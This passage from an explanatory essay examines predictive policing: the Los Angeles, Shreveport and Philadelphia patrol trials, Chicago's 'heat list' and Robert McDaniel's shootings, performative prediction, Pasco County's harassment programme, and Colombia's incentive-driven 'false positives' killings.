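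Public reports of crime weaken the feedback loop even when patrol discoveries are not corrected, because they enter the record regardless of where police patrol. Suppose residents report 24 crimes a month in the East and 20 in the West, about twice as many in total as the patrols find. The East's share of patrols then settles at 57%, close to the 55% that its crime would justify. If residents report only a quarter as many crimes, the share settles at 63%. Reports therefore prevent a complete runaway, but the record still exaggerates the difference between East and West as long as it includes uncorrected discoveries.

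This assumes that people in both districts are equally likely to report crimes. Police hear of only about half of violent crimes, and if residents of the West stopped calling them, police would send patrols to the East because of the reports alone. The correction can't fix that, because it adjusts only for what patrols find.

In the model, patrols also never prevent crime. If a patrol car deters burglars, victims in that square will report fewer burglaries, and the software will send the next patrol elsewhere. A feedback loop that is plausible for drug offences may therefore be weak, or even run in reverse, for burglary. Data from Southwest Los Angeles show a faint sign of this deterrence. The software's squares contained 4.7% of the division's crime on days when officers didn't have its map and 3.9% on days when they did, but the difference, 46 crimes against 38, could easily be chance.

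### What happened when police used the forecasts

The evidence that supporters cite most is a trial that Mohler and colleagues ran in three Los Angeles police divisions on 510 days between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, the software and a crime analyst separately chose map squares for officers to patrol, and a random draw decided which map the officers got. The maps looked the same, and the officers didn't know there were two kinds. On the days officers used them, the software's squares contained 4.2% of the targeted property crimes and the analysts' squares contained 2.2%.

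In the Southwest test, on days when officers didn't have the software's map, the software picked about 4,700 squares, and 46 crimes occurred in them, or about one for every hundred squares. Even a forecast twice as good as an analyst's therefore sends most patrols to places where none of the listed crimes would have happened that shift.

The trial's headline result is a 7.4% fall in crime, or 4.3 fewer crimes per division per week. This estimate comes from comparing days on which officers spent more or less time in the squares the software selected, with about one fewer crime for every 1,000 minutes of patrol. The trial randomised which map officers received, but not how long they spent in the squares. Officers went there when they had time to spare, and they had more of it on days with fewer calls. Quiet days would therefore have both longer patrols and less crime even if the patrols had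 no effect.

It is safer to compare all the days with one map to all the days with the other. In the Foothill division, which had 62 days of each kind, there were 346 crimes on the software's days and 347 on the analyst's. In North Hollywood, crimes averaged 8.7 a day with the software's map and 8.9 with the analyst's. These figures show no clear advantage for the software and no sign of harm, although an effect of a few per cent would be hard to detect.

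Two of the trial's authors co-founded PredPol, and three more sat on its advisory board. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018), both founders and a co-author (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler) put the fall in crime under the analysts' maps at 3.5% and said the estimates were too imprecise to show that the software had done better.

Shreveport ran its trial in 2012 with software that its police department had built. The research organisation RAND evaluated the trial in *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (Hunt, Saunders and Hollywood, 2014). Three districts received maps of blocks where the software forecast at least a 40% chance of a property crime in the next month. Three similar districts received ordinary maps of recent crimes. Both groups had overtime money for extra patrols, so the trial tested the effect of the forecasts rather than the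 effect of extra patrols.

Property crime didn't fall significantly more in the districts with forecasts. In two of them, which shared a commander, it fell by 35% relative to their comparison districts during the first four months. Officers there worked hard at first, but the hours spent on the project had dropped by more than 60% by the end, and the gain disappeared. With only six districts, the trial could have missed a real effect. The evaluators also suspected that officers learned little from the forecasts that they couldn't see on an ordinary crime map.

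In *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment*, Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues (2020) tested what officers should do with a crime forecast. They randomly assigned 20 police districts to four groups of five. Each district had three forecast squares a day, each about the size of a city block. In one group, officers heard about the day's squares at roll call. Another group also had a marked car that did little except patrol the squares, and a third had an unmarked car. The fourth group carried on as usual. The researchers counted crime in the forecast squares and the ones next to them during an eight-hour shift.

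Over three months in the summer of 2015, areas with marked cars had 31% fewer property crimes than expected. The uncertainty ranges from 73% fewer to 78% more, so the result is encouraging but weak. The other two approaches made no noticeable difference. Ratcliffe and colleagues thought that even a 31% reduction was probably too small to affect property crime across a whole district, because so few crimes happen in a handful of blocks.

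Later evidence has not strengthened the case for the software. According to *What Works in American Policing, Part 6*, a review by the US think tank R Street, the Los Angeles police department's inspector general found too little data to show that PredPol reduced crime, and the department dropped it in 2020. A 2023 analysis of about 23,600 predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, found that they almost never matched a reported crime, though a low hit rate is normal for such small squares, as the Los Angeles figures show. *The Effectiveness of Big Data-Driven Predictive Policing* (2024) reviewed 161 articles. By R Street's account, only six met the strongest standard of evidence, which required a randomised field test and a check on whether crime had simply moved.

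### Did the forecasts change whom police arrested?

The Oakland simulation raised the concern that forecasts would direct more policing at minority residents. Brantingham and colleagues checked this against arrests during the Los Angeles trial. Across the three divisions, black, Latino and white people made up about the same shares of those arrested on days with the software's map as on days with an analyst's. The total number of arrests didn't differ significantly either.

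Arrests inside the squares roughly doubled, from 33 to 61 in Foothill, from 34 to 57 in North Hollywood (after adjusting for the number of days) and from 102 to 208 in Southwest. The software's squares also had more reported crime, and they had no more arrests per crime than the analysts' squares. In Southwest, black people made up 70% of those arrested in the analysts' squares and 76% in the software's, a difference that chance could explain.

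The test provides only limited reassurance. Only about 3% of all arrests took place in the analysts' squares and 6% in the software's, so even a large shift inside the squares would barely have changed the totals. The data don't cover stops and searches that ended without an arrest. The test also compares the software only with the analysts, whose own choices may have been unfair. Brantingham and colleagues disclose in the published version that two of them were directors of PredPol.

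The Los Angeles result doesn't contradict the one from Oakland, because the Los Angeles software learned from burglaries and thefts that victims had mostly reported, while the Oakland simulation used drug offences that officers had mostly found. Brantingham and colleagues say that "pessimism may be warranted" if departments feed such software data on arrests or on offences that officers can choose whether to pursue.

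### When a misdirected patrol means more violence

The feedback loop can send patrols to the wrong places and subject some communities to far more policing than others for the same behaviour. This does not prove that predictive policing makes neighbourhoods more dangerous, though people often treat it as proof. If police arrest drug users in West Oakland and ignore those elsewhere, that is a serious side harm, but the number of people shot or beaten may stay the same. Violence rises only if patrols leave places where they would have prevented it, or increase it where they go.

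The harm the loop does depends on how unevenly it divides the patrols. Suppose that patrols in the urn model's two districts prevent 12√x + 10√y assaults a year, where x and y are the numbers out of every 100 patrols that go to the East and the West. An even split prevents about 156. With 71 patrols in the East, the share that a force with complete records would reach after ten years, the number prevented falls by less than one. With 99 patrols in the East it falls to 129, so the loop has led to about 26 more assaults a year than there would have been with an even split. The loss would be greater if the records were of drug offences and most of the assaults happened in the West. If a sergeant had already been sending nearly every patrol to the East, the software would have changed little.

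There is good evidence that the location of patrols matters. *Can increasing preventive patrol in large geographic areas reduce crime?* (2024), a review of patrol studies, concludes that patrols prevent more crime when police direct them more precisely to particular places and times. An earlier experiment with foot patrols in Philadelphia, which Mohler and colleagues describe, found 23% less crime in areas with patrols than in similar areas without them. Sending such patrols to the wrong place would lose that benefit.

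Evidence that forecasts have drawn patrols away from violence is much harder to find. The Los Angeles trial counted crime across whole divisions, so it would have picked up a large rise outside the squares, but it counted only property crime and used only officers' spare time. In Philadelphia, the dedicated cars came from ordinary patrol duty and from units such as drug squads. Ratcliffe and colleagues note that this may have slowed responses to other calls, as the gunshot alerts did in Chicago, or affected crime elsewhere in the district, but they didn't measure either effect.

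The Philadelphia experiment measured violence in the forecast areas in a second phase, from November 2015 to January 2016. Compared with districts that carried on as usual, violent crime was 56% higher where officers were only told about the forecast squares, 24% higher where they also had a marked car, and 4% higher where they had an unmarked car instead. These percentages are based on very few crimes. The five comparison districts had 24 violent crimes in their forecast areas over the three months, so a 56% rise on that base would be about 13 more. None of the increases was statistically significant, and the researchers could think of no theoretical reason for them. The experiment directly tested whether acting on forecasts increases violence, but it was too small to answer the question.

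Patrols might also harm people in the areas they cover. Lum and Isaac argue that heavy policing harms people's mental and physical health and that more encounters create more opportunities for police violence. This is plausible, particularly where a forecast leads to stops. In Shreveport, officers in the forecast blocks looked for people breaking minor ordinances or acting suspiciously, questioned them, and searched those who had warrants. The published results of the three trials don't include counts of injuries in such encounters.

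Evidence suggests, however, that targeted policing can reduce crime. Braga (2024), in *Disorder policing to reduce crime*, combined 59 tests of policing aimed at disorder, such as public drinking and graffiti. On average, crime fell in the targeted areas, and the benefit spread to the areas around them. The review also notes concern that aggressive versions widen racial disparities in arrests. A department could therefore reduce crime in the squares it patrols and still treat the people who live there unfairly.

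## The Chicago list of people likely to shoot or be shot

Unlike most forecasts about a street corner, a forecast about a named person can change how police, prosecutors and neighbours treat that person. The best-studied example is the Strategic Subjects List, which Chicago police began using in March 2013 to reduce gun violence. Officers nicknamed it the "heat list". One man on the list says he was shot twice because of it.

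### From arrest records to 426 names

The first version of the list forecast who would be killed. Earlier research had found that people with social ties to murder victims were more likely to be murdered themselves, and the Illinois Institute of Technology built a model around such ties in arrest records. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), who evaluated the list for RAND in *Predictions put into practice*, explain that the model used only two numbers for each person, the counts of their first-degree and second-degree links to homicide victims. Suppose police arrest Alan and Ben together, and another time arrest Ben and Carl together. If someone later kills Carl, Ben has a first-degree link to a victim and Alan has a second-degree link.

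The model added up each person's links over the previous five years, giving recent ones more weight. Each additional link raised the estimated risk by more than the one before, so people with many links were rated thousands of times more likely to be killed than the general public. The evaluators thought such figures might reflect the shape of the fitted curve more than real danger, and the highest score was "500+". Neither the estimated risk nor the score measured whether the person had ever been violent.

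The plan was to list the 20 highest scorers in each police district and everyone with a score of 500 or more. Headquarters staff then revised the list using their own intelligence. Some districts had few high scorers and listed people with lower scores, while staff left out some high scorers elsewhere. The final list had 426 people, with an average of 19 earlier arrests.

### What commanders did with the list

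The department told its district commanders to act on the list but gave them almost no guidance on how. Saunders and colleagues interviewed commanders or their deputies in all 22 districts and watched 48 presentations at the meetings where senior managers hold commanders to account. In 68.8% of the presentations, nobody mentioned the list. In another 12.5%, someone mentioned it but nobody discussed it. In the rest, managers gave some advice, such as to stop arresting listed people for minor offences that led to immediate release and to look for ways to detain them for longer. The evaluators found no sign that managers checked whether anyone followed the advice.

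Most commanders chose "contact". In seven districts they sent officers to find the listed people, usually at home. In ten they asked officers to approach anyone on the list they happened to notice, and in five they did some of both. The head of a partner organisation had promised more. In a Verge article reproduced by the AI Incident Database, he said the programme would show people "the carrot and the stick", meaning help for those who wanted it and jail for those who stepped out of line. Only one district ran a formal version of that offer, in which the commander or her representative visited listed people with a charity worker. This formal version covered fewer than 5% of the people on the list.

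The department told the evaluators that after a shooting, police also looked at the people on the list as possible suspects, a use the list's design didn't support. Victims and offenders do overlap a good deal in Chicago, but the model estimated only the risk of being killed, so it couldn't distinguish a violent person from someone whose friends kept dying.

### What happened to the people on the list

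Homicides in Chicago were already declining when the list was introduced, and the list made no visible difference to the trend. Monthly homicides fell by about four when it started. Saunders and colleagues repeated the analysis as if the list had started in each of the six months before the real start, and found falls of similar size or larger every time, including a fall of six for February 2013.

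To study the effect on individuals, the evaluators needed to compare people on the list with similar people who weren't. The department's inconsistent selection had left many such people off the list. The evaluators started with 17,754 people who had been arrested before and had at least one link to a homicide victim. They gave more weight to those whose age, sex, race, police record and links more closely resembled those of people on the list. The weighted group carried about as much information as 273 equally weighted people, a figure called the *effective sample size*. People on the list still had higher risk scores, averaging 269 against 209, so the evaluators also adjusted for the remaining difference.

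The table shows their results for the following year. A ratio above 1 means the outcome was more common among people on the list. The ranges are calculated from the standard errors in the evaluation.

| Outcome | Ratio | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Victim of a shooting | 0.80 | 0.37 to 1.75 |
| Victim of a murder | 1.04 | 0.28 to 3.85 |
| Arrested for a shooting | 2.88 | 1.24 to 6.70 |
| Arrested for a murder | 1.57 | 0.64 to 3.89 |

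The study found no significant change in victimisation, but its estimate was very imprecise. It would probably have found no significant change even if the list had cut the risk of being shot by more than half or raised it by three-quarters.

The list also included only three of the 405 people killed in Chicago that year. Those three were 0.7% of the 426 people on the list, although the evaluators calculated that this was 233 times the rate for an average resident. Even if police had perfectly protected everyone on the list, the city's homicides would have fallen by less than 1%.

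People on the list were 50% more likely than the comparison group to have at least one contact card, the form on which officers record an encounter. Some of this difference may reflect better record-keeping, because commanders had asked for contact, which gave officers a reason to document it. Arrests overall did not rise significantly.

### More shootings, or more arrests for shootings?

The only statistically significant result in the table was the ratio of 2.88 for shooting arrests. It is based on nine arrests among people on the list and five in the matched group. If those five came from the equivalent of 273 people, the raw rates were 2.1% and 1.8%, so most of the difference would come from the statistical adjustment. The evaluators also tested several outcomes, which makes it more likely that one would be significant by chance.

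If the increase was real, it has two possible explanations. People on the list may have shot more people, perhaps because police attention provoked them or cut them off from friends and work, in which case the list had the opposite of its intended effect. Or they may have committed no more shootings than before but been easier to catch because detectives already had their names. That could even count as an improvement in justice, as long as the police arrested the right people.

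Saunders and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by looking at when the shootings took place. If the list had provoked new shootings, an unusually large share of those behind the arrests should have come after its introduction. The share was 80% for people on the list and 88% for the unweighted comparison group, so there was no sign of a surge. But the police had a shooting date for only five of the nine arrests of people on the list, and four of those five shootings came after the list was introduced. If one of the five had fallen on the other side of the introduction, the share would have been 60% or 100%, so the test does little to separate the explanations.

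The evaluators gave other reasons to doubt a surge. Commanders, who were otherwise frank about the list's problems, never mentioned one. This is weak evidence, since nobody would notice a few extra shootings in a city with about 400 murders a year. The evaluators also found that increased police contact didn't account for the extra arrests. That counts against the idea that repeated stops provoked people, but a single conspicuous visit could still have caused harm. The better evidence is the police's own account of checking the list for suspects, which would raise arrests without any change in violence.

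Saunders and colleagues found no convincing evidence of a backfire but concluded that "the possibility cannot be ruled out", which seems right. According to Upturn (2017), a research group that studied the list, the police disputed the evaluation's other finding, that the list hadn't reduced gun violence. Fortune (2016) reported that Hollywood, one of the evaluators, blamed the failure more on how the department ran the programme than on the idea of predictive policing.

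### Robert McDaniel

Matt Stroud's *Heat Listed* (The Verge, 2021) tells the story of Robert McDaniel, who lived in Austin, on Chicago's West Side. In mid-2013, when McDaniel was about 22, two uniformed officers, a neighbour who worked with the police, and another man came to his house. He had been arrested for marijuana offences and street gambling, but never for violence. They told him he was more likely than 99.9% of Chicagoans to shoot someone or be shot. They offered him help finding work or mental health care, and warned him that the police would be watching.

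McDaniel's neighbours saw police officers come to his door and leave without arresting him. He said officers then began to hang around the shop where he worked and question his managers. On one visit they had the owner open a safe, found a small amount of marijuana inside and charged McDaniel with possession. Friends began to suspect that he was an informer, and some stopped speaking to him.

McDaniel tried to clear his name in public. He spoke to the Chicago Tribune in 2013 and later to the makers of a German documentary, who filmed him at home and at work. The cameras made his neighbours more suspicious. After the filming, a group of men he knew asked him whether he was a "snitch". A day or two later, he says, someone lured him home with a phone call, and a man in a passing car shot him in the knee. In hospital, he asked a person connected with the gunman why it had happened, and the person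 told him that a lot of people didn't believe his story. In August 2020, two men shot him again in an alley near his home, and he says the reason was the same.

Much of this account relies on McDaniel's word. He couldn't give the date of the first shooting, and The Verge couldn't confirm it from police records, though the reporter saw his wounds and an uncle vouched for him. A surveillance video shows the second shooting. McDaniel says he knows who did it but won't tell the police.

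McDaniel was also in danger before the police visited him. According to Knight Science Journalism's summary of the Tribune's original story, the police commander who visited him knew that his best friend had been killed. Shootings were common among people on the list. In its first year, 29 of the 426 were shot or arrested for a shooting. Nine were arrested, so at least 20 were shot. At that rate, nearly three in ten would be shot over seven years, and about 17 people would be shot in two or more of those years. Some people on the list would therefore have had histories like McDaniel's even if the list had no effect on anyone.

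The stronger evidence for a causal link is McDaniel's account that people accused him of informing and then shot him. If his account is accurate, the list very probably contributed to the first shooting. The newspaper and the film crew probably contributed too. They came because of the list, so their involvement doesn't rule it out as a cause, but few other people on it had cameras in their homes. Even if the list got McDaniel shot, it may not have raised the risk for the other 425 people, and it may have steered some of them away from trouble. His case shows how a forecast could plausibly cause violence, but the evaluation couldn't determine whether the list caused more violence than it prevented across all 426.

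### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A *self-fulfilling prediction* makes the predicted event more likely because people act on the prediction. If McDaniel is right, his score was a self-fulfilling prediction. Anyone who later checked the list's accuracy would have counted it as correct, since the police had predicted that he would be involved in a shooting and he was.

The idea is much older than police software. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) traces the debate to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing a forecast can make it wrong. Computer scientists now use the term *performative prediction* for any forecast that influences its own outcome, whether it makes that outcome more or less likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues,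 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges a customer a higher interest rate because it thinks they may not repay a loan. The higher rate makes the loan harder to repay. A forecast of burglaries can instead make them less likely if it brings a patrol that deters the burglars.

Forecasters who notice that the data have shifted usually retrain the model on newer data, which can make matters worse. Suppose that a group of men would each have a 4% chance of being shot in a year if the police left them alone. Men with higher scores get more police visits, which make their neighbours more suspicious of them, so each percentage point of forecast risk adds half a point of real risk. The police start with a forecast of 4% and act on it, and 6% of the men are shot. They raise the forecast to 6%, and the next year 7% are shot. The figures gradually level off at 8%, because 4 plus half of 8 is 8.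 The forecast is then accurate, but the visits it prompts cause half of the shootings.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call a model in this position *performatively stable*, meaning that retraining it on the data it helped to produce would change nothing. They prove that repeated retraining leads to a stable model under certain conditions, including that small changes to the model have only limited effects on the world. But a stable model can still predict poorly. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which methods that search for stable models end up with the one with the largest prediction errors. Perdomo later proved that forecasters can always find predictions that match outcomes on average, however strongly the predictions affect those outcomes, but that such predictions may reveal nothing about who is at higher risk.

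This differs from the usual form of Goodhart's law, in which a measure drifts away from what it stood for. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, warns against treating performative prediction and Goodhart's law as the same idea. In the example of the 4% risk, the forecast becomes more accurate every year while the outcome gets worse. If the police take that accuracy as a sign that their programme is working, it is the proxy that fails.

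### When harm makes a forecast look better

Medicine has the same problem. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) imagine a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer, because of its side effects. The hospital uses a model to predict who will live for at least six months, and treats only those patients. People with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy, even though their tumours respond best to it. These patients now die even earlier, and the model is better than before at telling apart patients who live longer and patients who die sooner.

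The measure of accuracy in this work is the *AUC*. For shootings, it is the chance that a randomly chosen person who was shot had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who wasn't, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than random guessing, and 1 is perfect.

Suppose a police department scores 1,000 people and rates 200 of them as high risk. In the year before it acts on the scores, 20 of the high-risk people and 24 of the other 800 are shot. The next year, officers visit all 200 high-risk people and none of the others. The table compares the year before the visits with two possible results of the visits.

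| | High-risk people shot | Others shot | Total shot | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the visits | 20 | 24 | 44 | 0.63 |
| Visits cause harm | 30 | 24 | 54 | 0.69 |
| Visits help | 10 | 24 | 34 | 0.55 |

The forecast looks more accurate when the visits cause ten more shootings and less accurate when they prevent ten. A department that chose which programmes to keep by the accuracy of their forecasts would therefore keep the harmful visits and end the helpful ones.

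Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove when this pattern must occur. In the simplest case that resembles policing, nobody received the intervention before, the high-risk group receives it now, and the outcome is something bad. If the AUC then rises, the intervention has done harm. Chicago's home visits had not shown a benefit in trials. Medical treatments normally have to do so before doctors can use them widely, so van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that this combination should be uncommon in medicine.

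They also studied *calibration*. A model is well calibrated if about 10% of the people it gives a 10% risk go on to have the outcome, and likewise for other risk levels. They show that a model that is well calibrated both before and after people start acting on it can't have been useful, because either the decisions stayed the same or the changed decisions made no difference. In the example, the forecast for the high-risk group is 10%, but 15% or 5% would be shot, so checking calibration would reveal the effect and its direction.

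These proofs assume a score with two levels, an earlier policy that treated everyone alike, and no other changes. Chicago didn't meet these conditions. Its police were already stopping and arresting the people on the list, and according to The Verge, shootings in the city rose by 46% from 2015 to 2016 for reasons that nobody has tied to the list. A change in the accuracy of the list's scores would therefore be hard to interpret.

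The argument does undercut one claim made for the list. Saunders and colleagues report that, according to the Illinois Institute of Technology, 29% of the top 400 people in an improved version were involved in gun violence within 18 months. That forecast is impressive, but it can't show that the programme was reducing violence. A successful programme would have lowered the figure, and if the count included people arrested for shootings, detectives who looked first at people on the list would have raised it even if nobody fired an extra shot.

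### Later versions and the end of the list

By the time RAND published its evaluation of version 1, the police were using version 5. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) describes how later versions estimated a person's chance of becoming a "party to violence", as victim or offender, over the next 18 months. They used the person's age at the latest arrest, earlier incidents as a victim of shootings or assaults, and arrests for violence and weapons. Version 5 also used drug arrests and gang membership.

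By July 2018, the list of 426 people had grown into a set of scores for 399,412, almost everyone the police had arrested in the previous four years. A driver arrested for speeding could have a score. The department had no identification number for victims, so people who had been shot but never arrested were not scored, even though the programme began as a forecast of victims.

Police used the scores to choose people for visits offering social services, and could also use them to select repeat offenders for tougher prosecution. From March 2015 they included scores in arrest reports, which prosecutors could read. Under department rules, a person who had received a warning visit could face harsher charges if arrested later, even with no prior convictions. Every sworn officer could look up the scores, and the department didn't monitor who did. Senior staff told the inspector general that no outside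 agency had access, but the county sheriff had been receiving scores under a signed agreement since 2015.

Many officers misunderstood what the scores meant. One district commander estimated that about 95% of the people with scores were gang members or associates, but police records identified 16.3% as gang members. The scores were also out of date because the department didn't recalculate them between August 2016 and January 2019. Someone who had stayed out of trouble for two years during that period kept the same score.

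Neither RAND nor the police evaluated versions 2 to 5, so the best evidence about the programme concerns a small early list that most commanders seem to have ignored. There is almost no evidence about the much larger list that replaced it. Higher scores in arrest reports may have led to longer sentences or more hostile stops, which would be serious side harms, but nobody has measured whether the scores also led to more shootings.

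The department ended the programme on 1 November 2019, after its $3.8 million in federal grants ran out. It had made no plan to continue without the grants and hadn't obtained a copy of the model from the university. The warning visits continued, but officers chose whom to visit by other means.

### Pasco County, Florida

The sheriff of Pasco County, near Tampa, began a similar programme called "intelligence-led policing" in 2011. His office used a list of people it thought likely to commit crimes, and deputies checked on them at all hours. Tampa Bay Times' *How a Florida Sheriff harasses families* reports that the programme affected nearly 1,000 people in five years, at least one in ten of them aged 17 or younger. Reporters counted more than 12,500 checks, according to Brewminate.

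Forecasts led to their own confirmation more directly in Pasco County than in Chicago, because deputies looked for reasons to arrest the people on the list, or to fine them and their families. The Institute for Justice (2021), the law firm that later sued the sheriff, reported that a former deputy said his orders were to "make their lives miserable until they move or sue". Robert Jones, whose teenage son was a target, told FOX 13's *Pasco Sheriff’s Office settles lawsuit over controversial data-driven policing program* that deputies came to his home hundreds of times in a year. They arrested his son 16 times and Jones six times. Darlene Deegan's son had an opioid addiction, and her family was fined $3,000 for petty housing-code violations, according to Reason (2024). An arrest that results from this kind of attention is poor evidence of what the person would otherwise have done, even though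 it appears to confirm the forecast.

The office also used school district records to label schoolchildren "at risk". Techdirt's *Florida Sheriff’s Office Agrees To End ‘Predictive Policing’ Program That Targeted Students* lists the criteria, which included a single D in a semester, three or four absences in a quarter, and having been the victim of a crime.

Jones, Deegan and two other residents sued in federal court in March 2021, arguing that the programme violated their rights to free association, to security against unreasonable searches and to due process. A judge refused to dismiss the case that August, and the sheriff settled on the eve of trial in December 2024. In *Case Closed*, Wilson (2024) announced on behalf of the residents' lawyers that the sheriff had admitted that the programme led to repeated constitutional violations and had promised never to restart it. The residents received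 $105,000 from a sheriffs' insurance fund, according to 101.5 The Vibe's *Pasco County Sheriff’s Office Settles Predictive Policing Case*.

The settlement establishes that the programme had a serious harmful side effect, but the evidence about violence is much weaker. The sheriff's office credited the programme with a fall in burglaries, thefts and car thefts. Tampa Bay Times' *Targeted* found that property crime had fallen by similar amounts in the seven largest nearby police jurisdictions, and that violent crime had risen only in Pasco. The sheriff's office replied, in Tampa Bay Times' *Read the Pasco Sheriff’s Office response to our investigation*, that many of those neighbours also used intelligence-led policing, so the approach might deserve credit for the fall everywhere.

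If that is true, the comparison can't show whether the approach reduced property crime, and the approach is less likely to have caused Pasco's rise in violence, because the neighbours had no such rise. The harassment that set Pasco's version apart could still have caused it, but comparing one police jurisdiction with seven others can't distinguish that effect from local causes unrelated to the programme. The programme may have increased violence in Pasco, but the evidence is weaker than the newspaper's contrast suggests.

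## Targets that reward officials for killing or for hiding crime

Chicago's commanders could mostly ignore the list of likely shooters because their superiors seldom asked about it, but officials can't ignore a count that determines their pay or promotion. Some respond by doing the job better, while others cause the events being counted or falsify the record. Rewarding soldiers for dead guerrillas tempts them to kill other people and report them as guerrillas. Police commanders who are rewarded for low crime figures are tempted to hide crimes, for example by recording a robbery as lost property. Killing to raise the count adds violence directly, whereas falsifying crime records adds none by itself but can leave people unprotected later.

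### Rewards for combat kills in Colombia

Álvaro Uribe became president of Colombia in 2002, after a campaign dominated by the war with two guerrilla groups, the FARC and the ELN. Under his "Democratic Security" policy, the army grew from about 160,000 soldiers to about 430,000 by the end of the decade. Commanders also began to reward units for killing guerrillas. The rewards included leave, medals, training courses and promotion (Acemoglu, Fergusson and colleagues, 2020, *The Perils of High-Powered Incentives*). One soldier told a United Nations investigator that a killing earned his unit 15 days off, and that soldiers tried to "earn" leave as important holidays approached.

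A secret directive of November 2005 added payments for killing or capturing members of armed groups, for seized weapons and for information. The payments were in principle for civilian informants, but the text didn't exclude soldiers, and some collected them. The directive allowed only 15 rewards for top leaders but set no limit for the rank and file. A unit didn't need a superior's approval before an operation, and it could wait until after a killing to produce the intelligence that justified it.

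The directive also paid for captures, but in practice many commanders wanted deaths. Colombia's Special Jurisdiction for Peace (JEP, its Spanish initials) is a court set up under the 2016 peace accord with the FARC. It found that combat kills became the army's main indicator of success between 2005 and 2008, according to Radio Santa Fe's *JEP identifica a 10 generales retirados del Ejército como máximos responsables* (2026). General Mario Montoya led the army for most of that period. Semana's *JEP envió a Mario Montoya y a dos generales (r)* reports that the court found he set numerical targets, ranked units against each other and used radio programmes to press them for kills. The court also found that he kept up this pressure despite knowing of complaints about executions. Montoya denies responsibility.

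Soldiers met the demand by murdering civilians and reporting them as guerrillas killed in combat. Colombians call these deaths "false positives". Caracol Radio's *Mario Montoya y otros dos generales en retiro no aceptaron responsabilidad* (2026) describes four methods the court identified. Soldiers killed people accused of helping an armed group, lured others with false job offers, finished off the wounded and defenceless, and used their control of an area to pick victims there. They then put weapons on the bodies, sometimes carelessly. Photographs showed one victim with his boots on the wrong feet, and forensic tests showed that nobody had fired the gun found with another.

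According to Acemoglu and colleagues, soldiers typically chose victims at the margins of society, such as petty criminals, the homeless and the mentally ill. Infobae's *Coronel (r) Juan Carlos Figueroa aceptó su responsabilidad en falsos positivos* (2026) lists victims of one battalion in 2004 and 2005. They include farm workers, young people who had left home to look for work, and Nohemí Pacheco Zabatá, a 13-year-old indigenous Wiwa girl.

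The practice collapsed after the press reported in 2008 that the army had abducted and murdered 22 men from Soacha, a town on the edge of Bogotá. The government rewrote the directive, dismissed senior officers and set up a special unit of prosecutors.

### The victims and the rulings

In 2021 Colombia's JEP court put the number of "false positive" victims between 2002 and 2008 at 6,400 or more, nearly three times the 2,249 that prosecutors had acknowledged (Taipei Times, 2021). Dorado Suaza (2026), in *Colombia’s JEP increases number of ‘false positive’ killings to 7,837*, explains that the total announced in April 2026 covers a longer period, from 1990 to 2016. The two figures can't be compared directly. By November the court had named 7,961 victims for the longer period, according to El Espectador's *JEP eleva a 7.961 las víctimas de falsos positivos*, which describes 150 merged databases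 and 1,018 reports.

The judges have established when, where and how a smaller number of people died. Radio Santa Fe puts the number at 2,702, killed in 1,625 incidents between 2002 and 2008, with a peak of 856 deaths in 2007. Another 44 people survived.

The first sentence for these killings came in September 2025, when the court sanctioned 12 retired soldiers from the La Popa battalion for 135 deaths, according to El Espectador's *Víctimas de secuestros y falsos positivos*. Defendants who admit their part early avoid prison and instead do restorative work under restrictions on their liberty. That December, retired Colonel Hernán Mejía Gutiérrez received 20 years, the court's maximum, for 72 killings, JusticeInfo reports. Colonel Juan Carlos Figueroa, who led La Popa in 2004 and 2005, admitted responsibility only after his case had begun. In October 2026 he received six years and three months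 for 38 killings. The court also revoked the decorations he had won for operational results, according to Caracol Radio's *JEP impone sanción de 6 años y 3 meses al coronel (r)* (2026).

On 13 November 2026 the court sanctioned five former soldiers for 35 deaths around Dabeiba, in the north-west. Caracol Radio's *La JEP impone Sanciones Propias a cinco exmilitares por ‘falsos positivos’* (2026) describes how soldiers lured some victims there from Medellín and Turbo and hid bodies in town cemeteries. Six days later, in a decision that wasn't a conviction, the court named ten retired generals, including Montoya, among those most responsible for the spread of the killings. It called on seven to acknowledge their responsibility and sent the other three, who had already refused, to its prosecution unit.

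The rulings establish that soldiers murdered people to raise a count. In its charges for 200 killings in the department of Huila, JEP (2023) concluded that soldiers had staged combats to gain professional benefits and to make the public feel safer than it was. But the rulings don't measure how many deaths would have happened without the rewards. Radio Santa Fe reports that the court traced the earlier killings partly to other causes, including collusion with paramilitary groups and a habit of treating civilians as guerrilla supporters.

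### An agent with several tasks

The economic theory behind this comes from a 1991 paper by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom. In their model, an employee divides effort among several tasks, but the employer can measure the results of only some of them. A bonus for the measured work can draw effort away from the rest. The police force that moved its hours from investigations to street stops had this problem. If the unmeasured work matters enough, the employer does better to pay a flat salary.

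Acemoglu and colleagues adapt the model to soldiers. An officer can put effort into fighting guerrillas or into murdering civilians, and both can add to the number of kills he reports. In the simplest case, where neither kind of effort makes the other easier or harder, the effort he puts into murder is:

effort = π × s × α ÷ c

Here s is the strength of the reward, π is how much the officer cares about it, and α is the share of a false kill that he can pass off as real, which is higher where courts are weak. The burden of this effort grows as he does more of it, at a rate set by c.

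Because the first three terms multiply, the danger of a given bonus depends on the officer and the place. Doubling the reward increases the effort put into murder by eight times as much where α is 0.8 as where it is 0.1. In the model, officers who profit from false kills also have a motive to weaken the courts further, provided they aren't too averse to risk.

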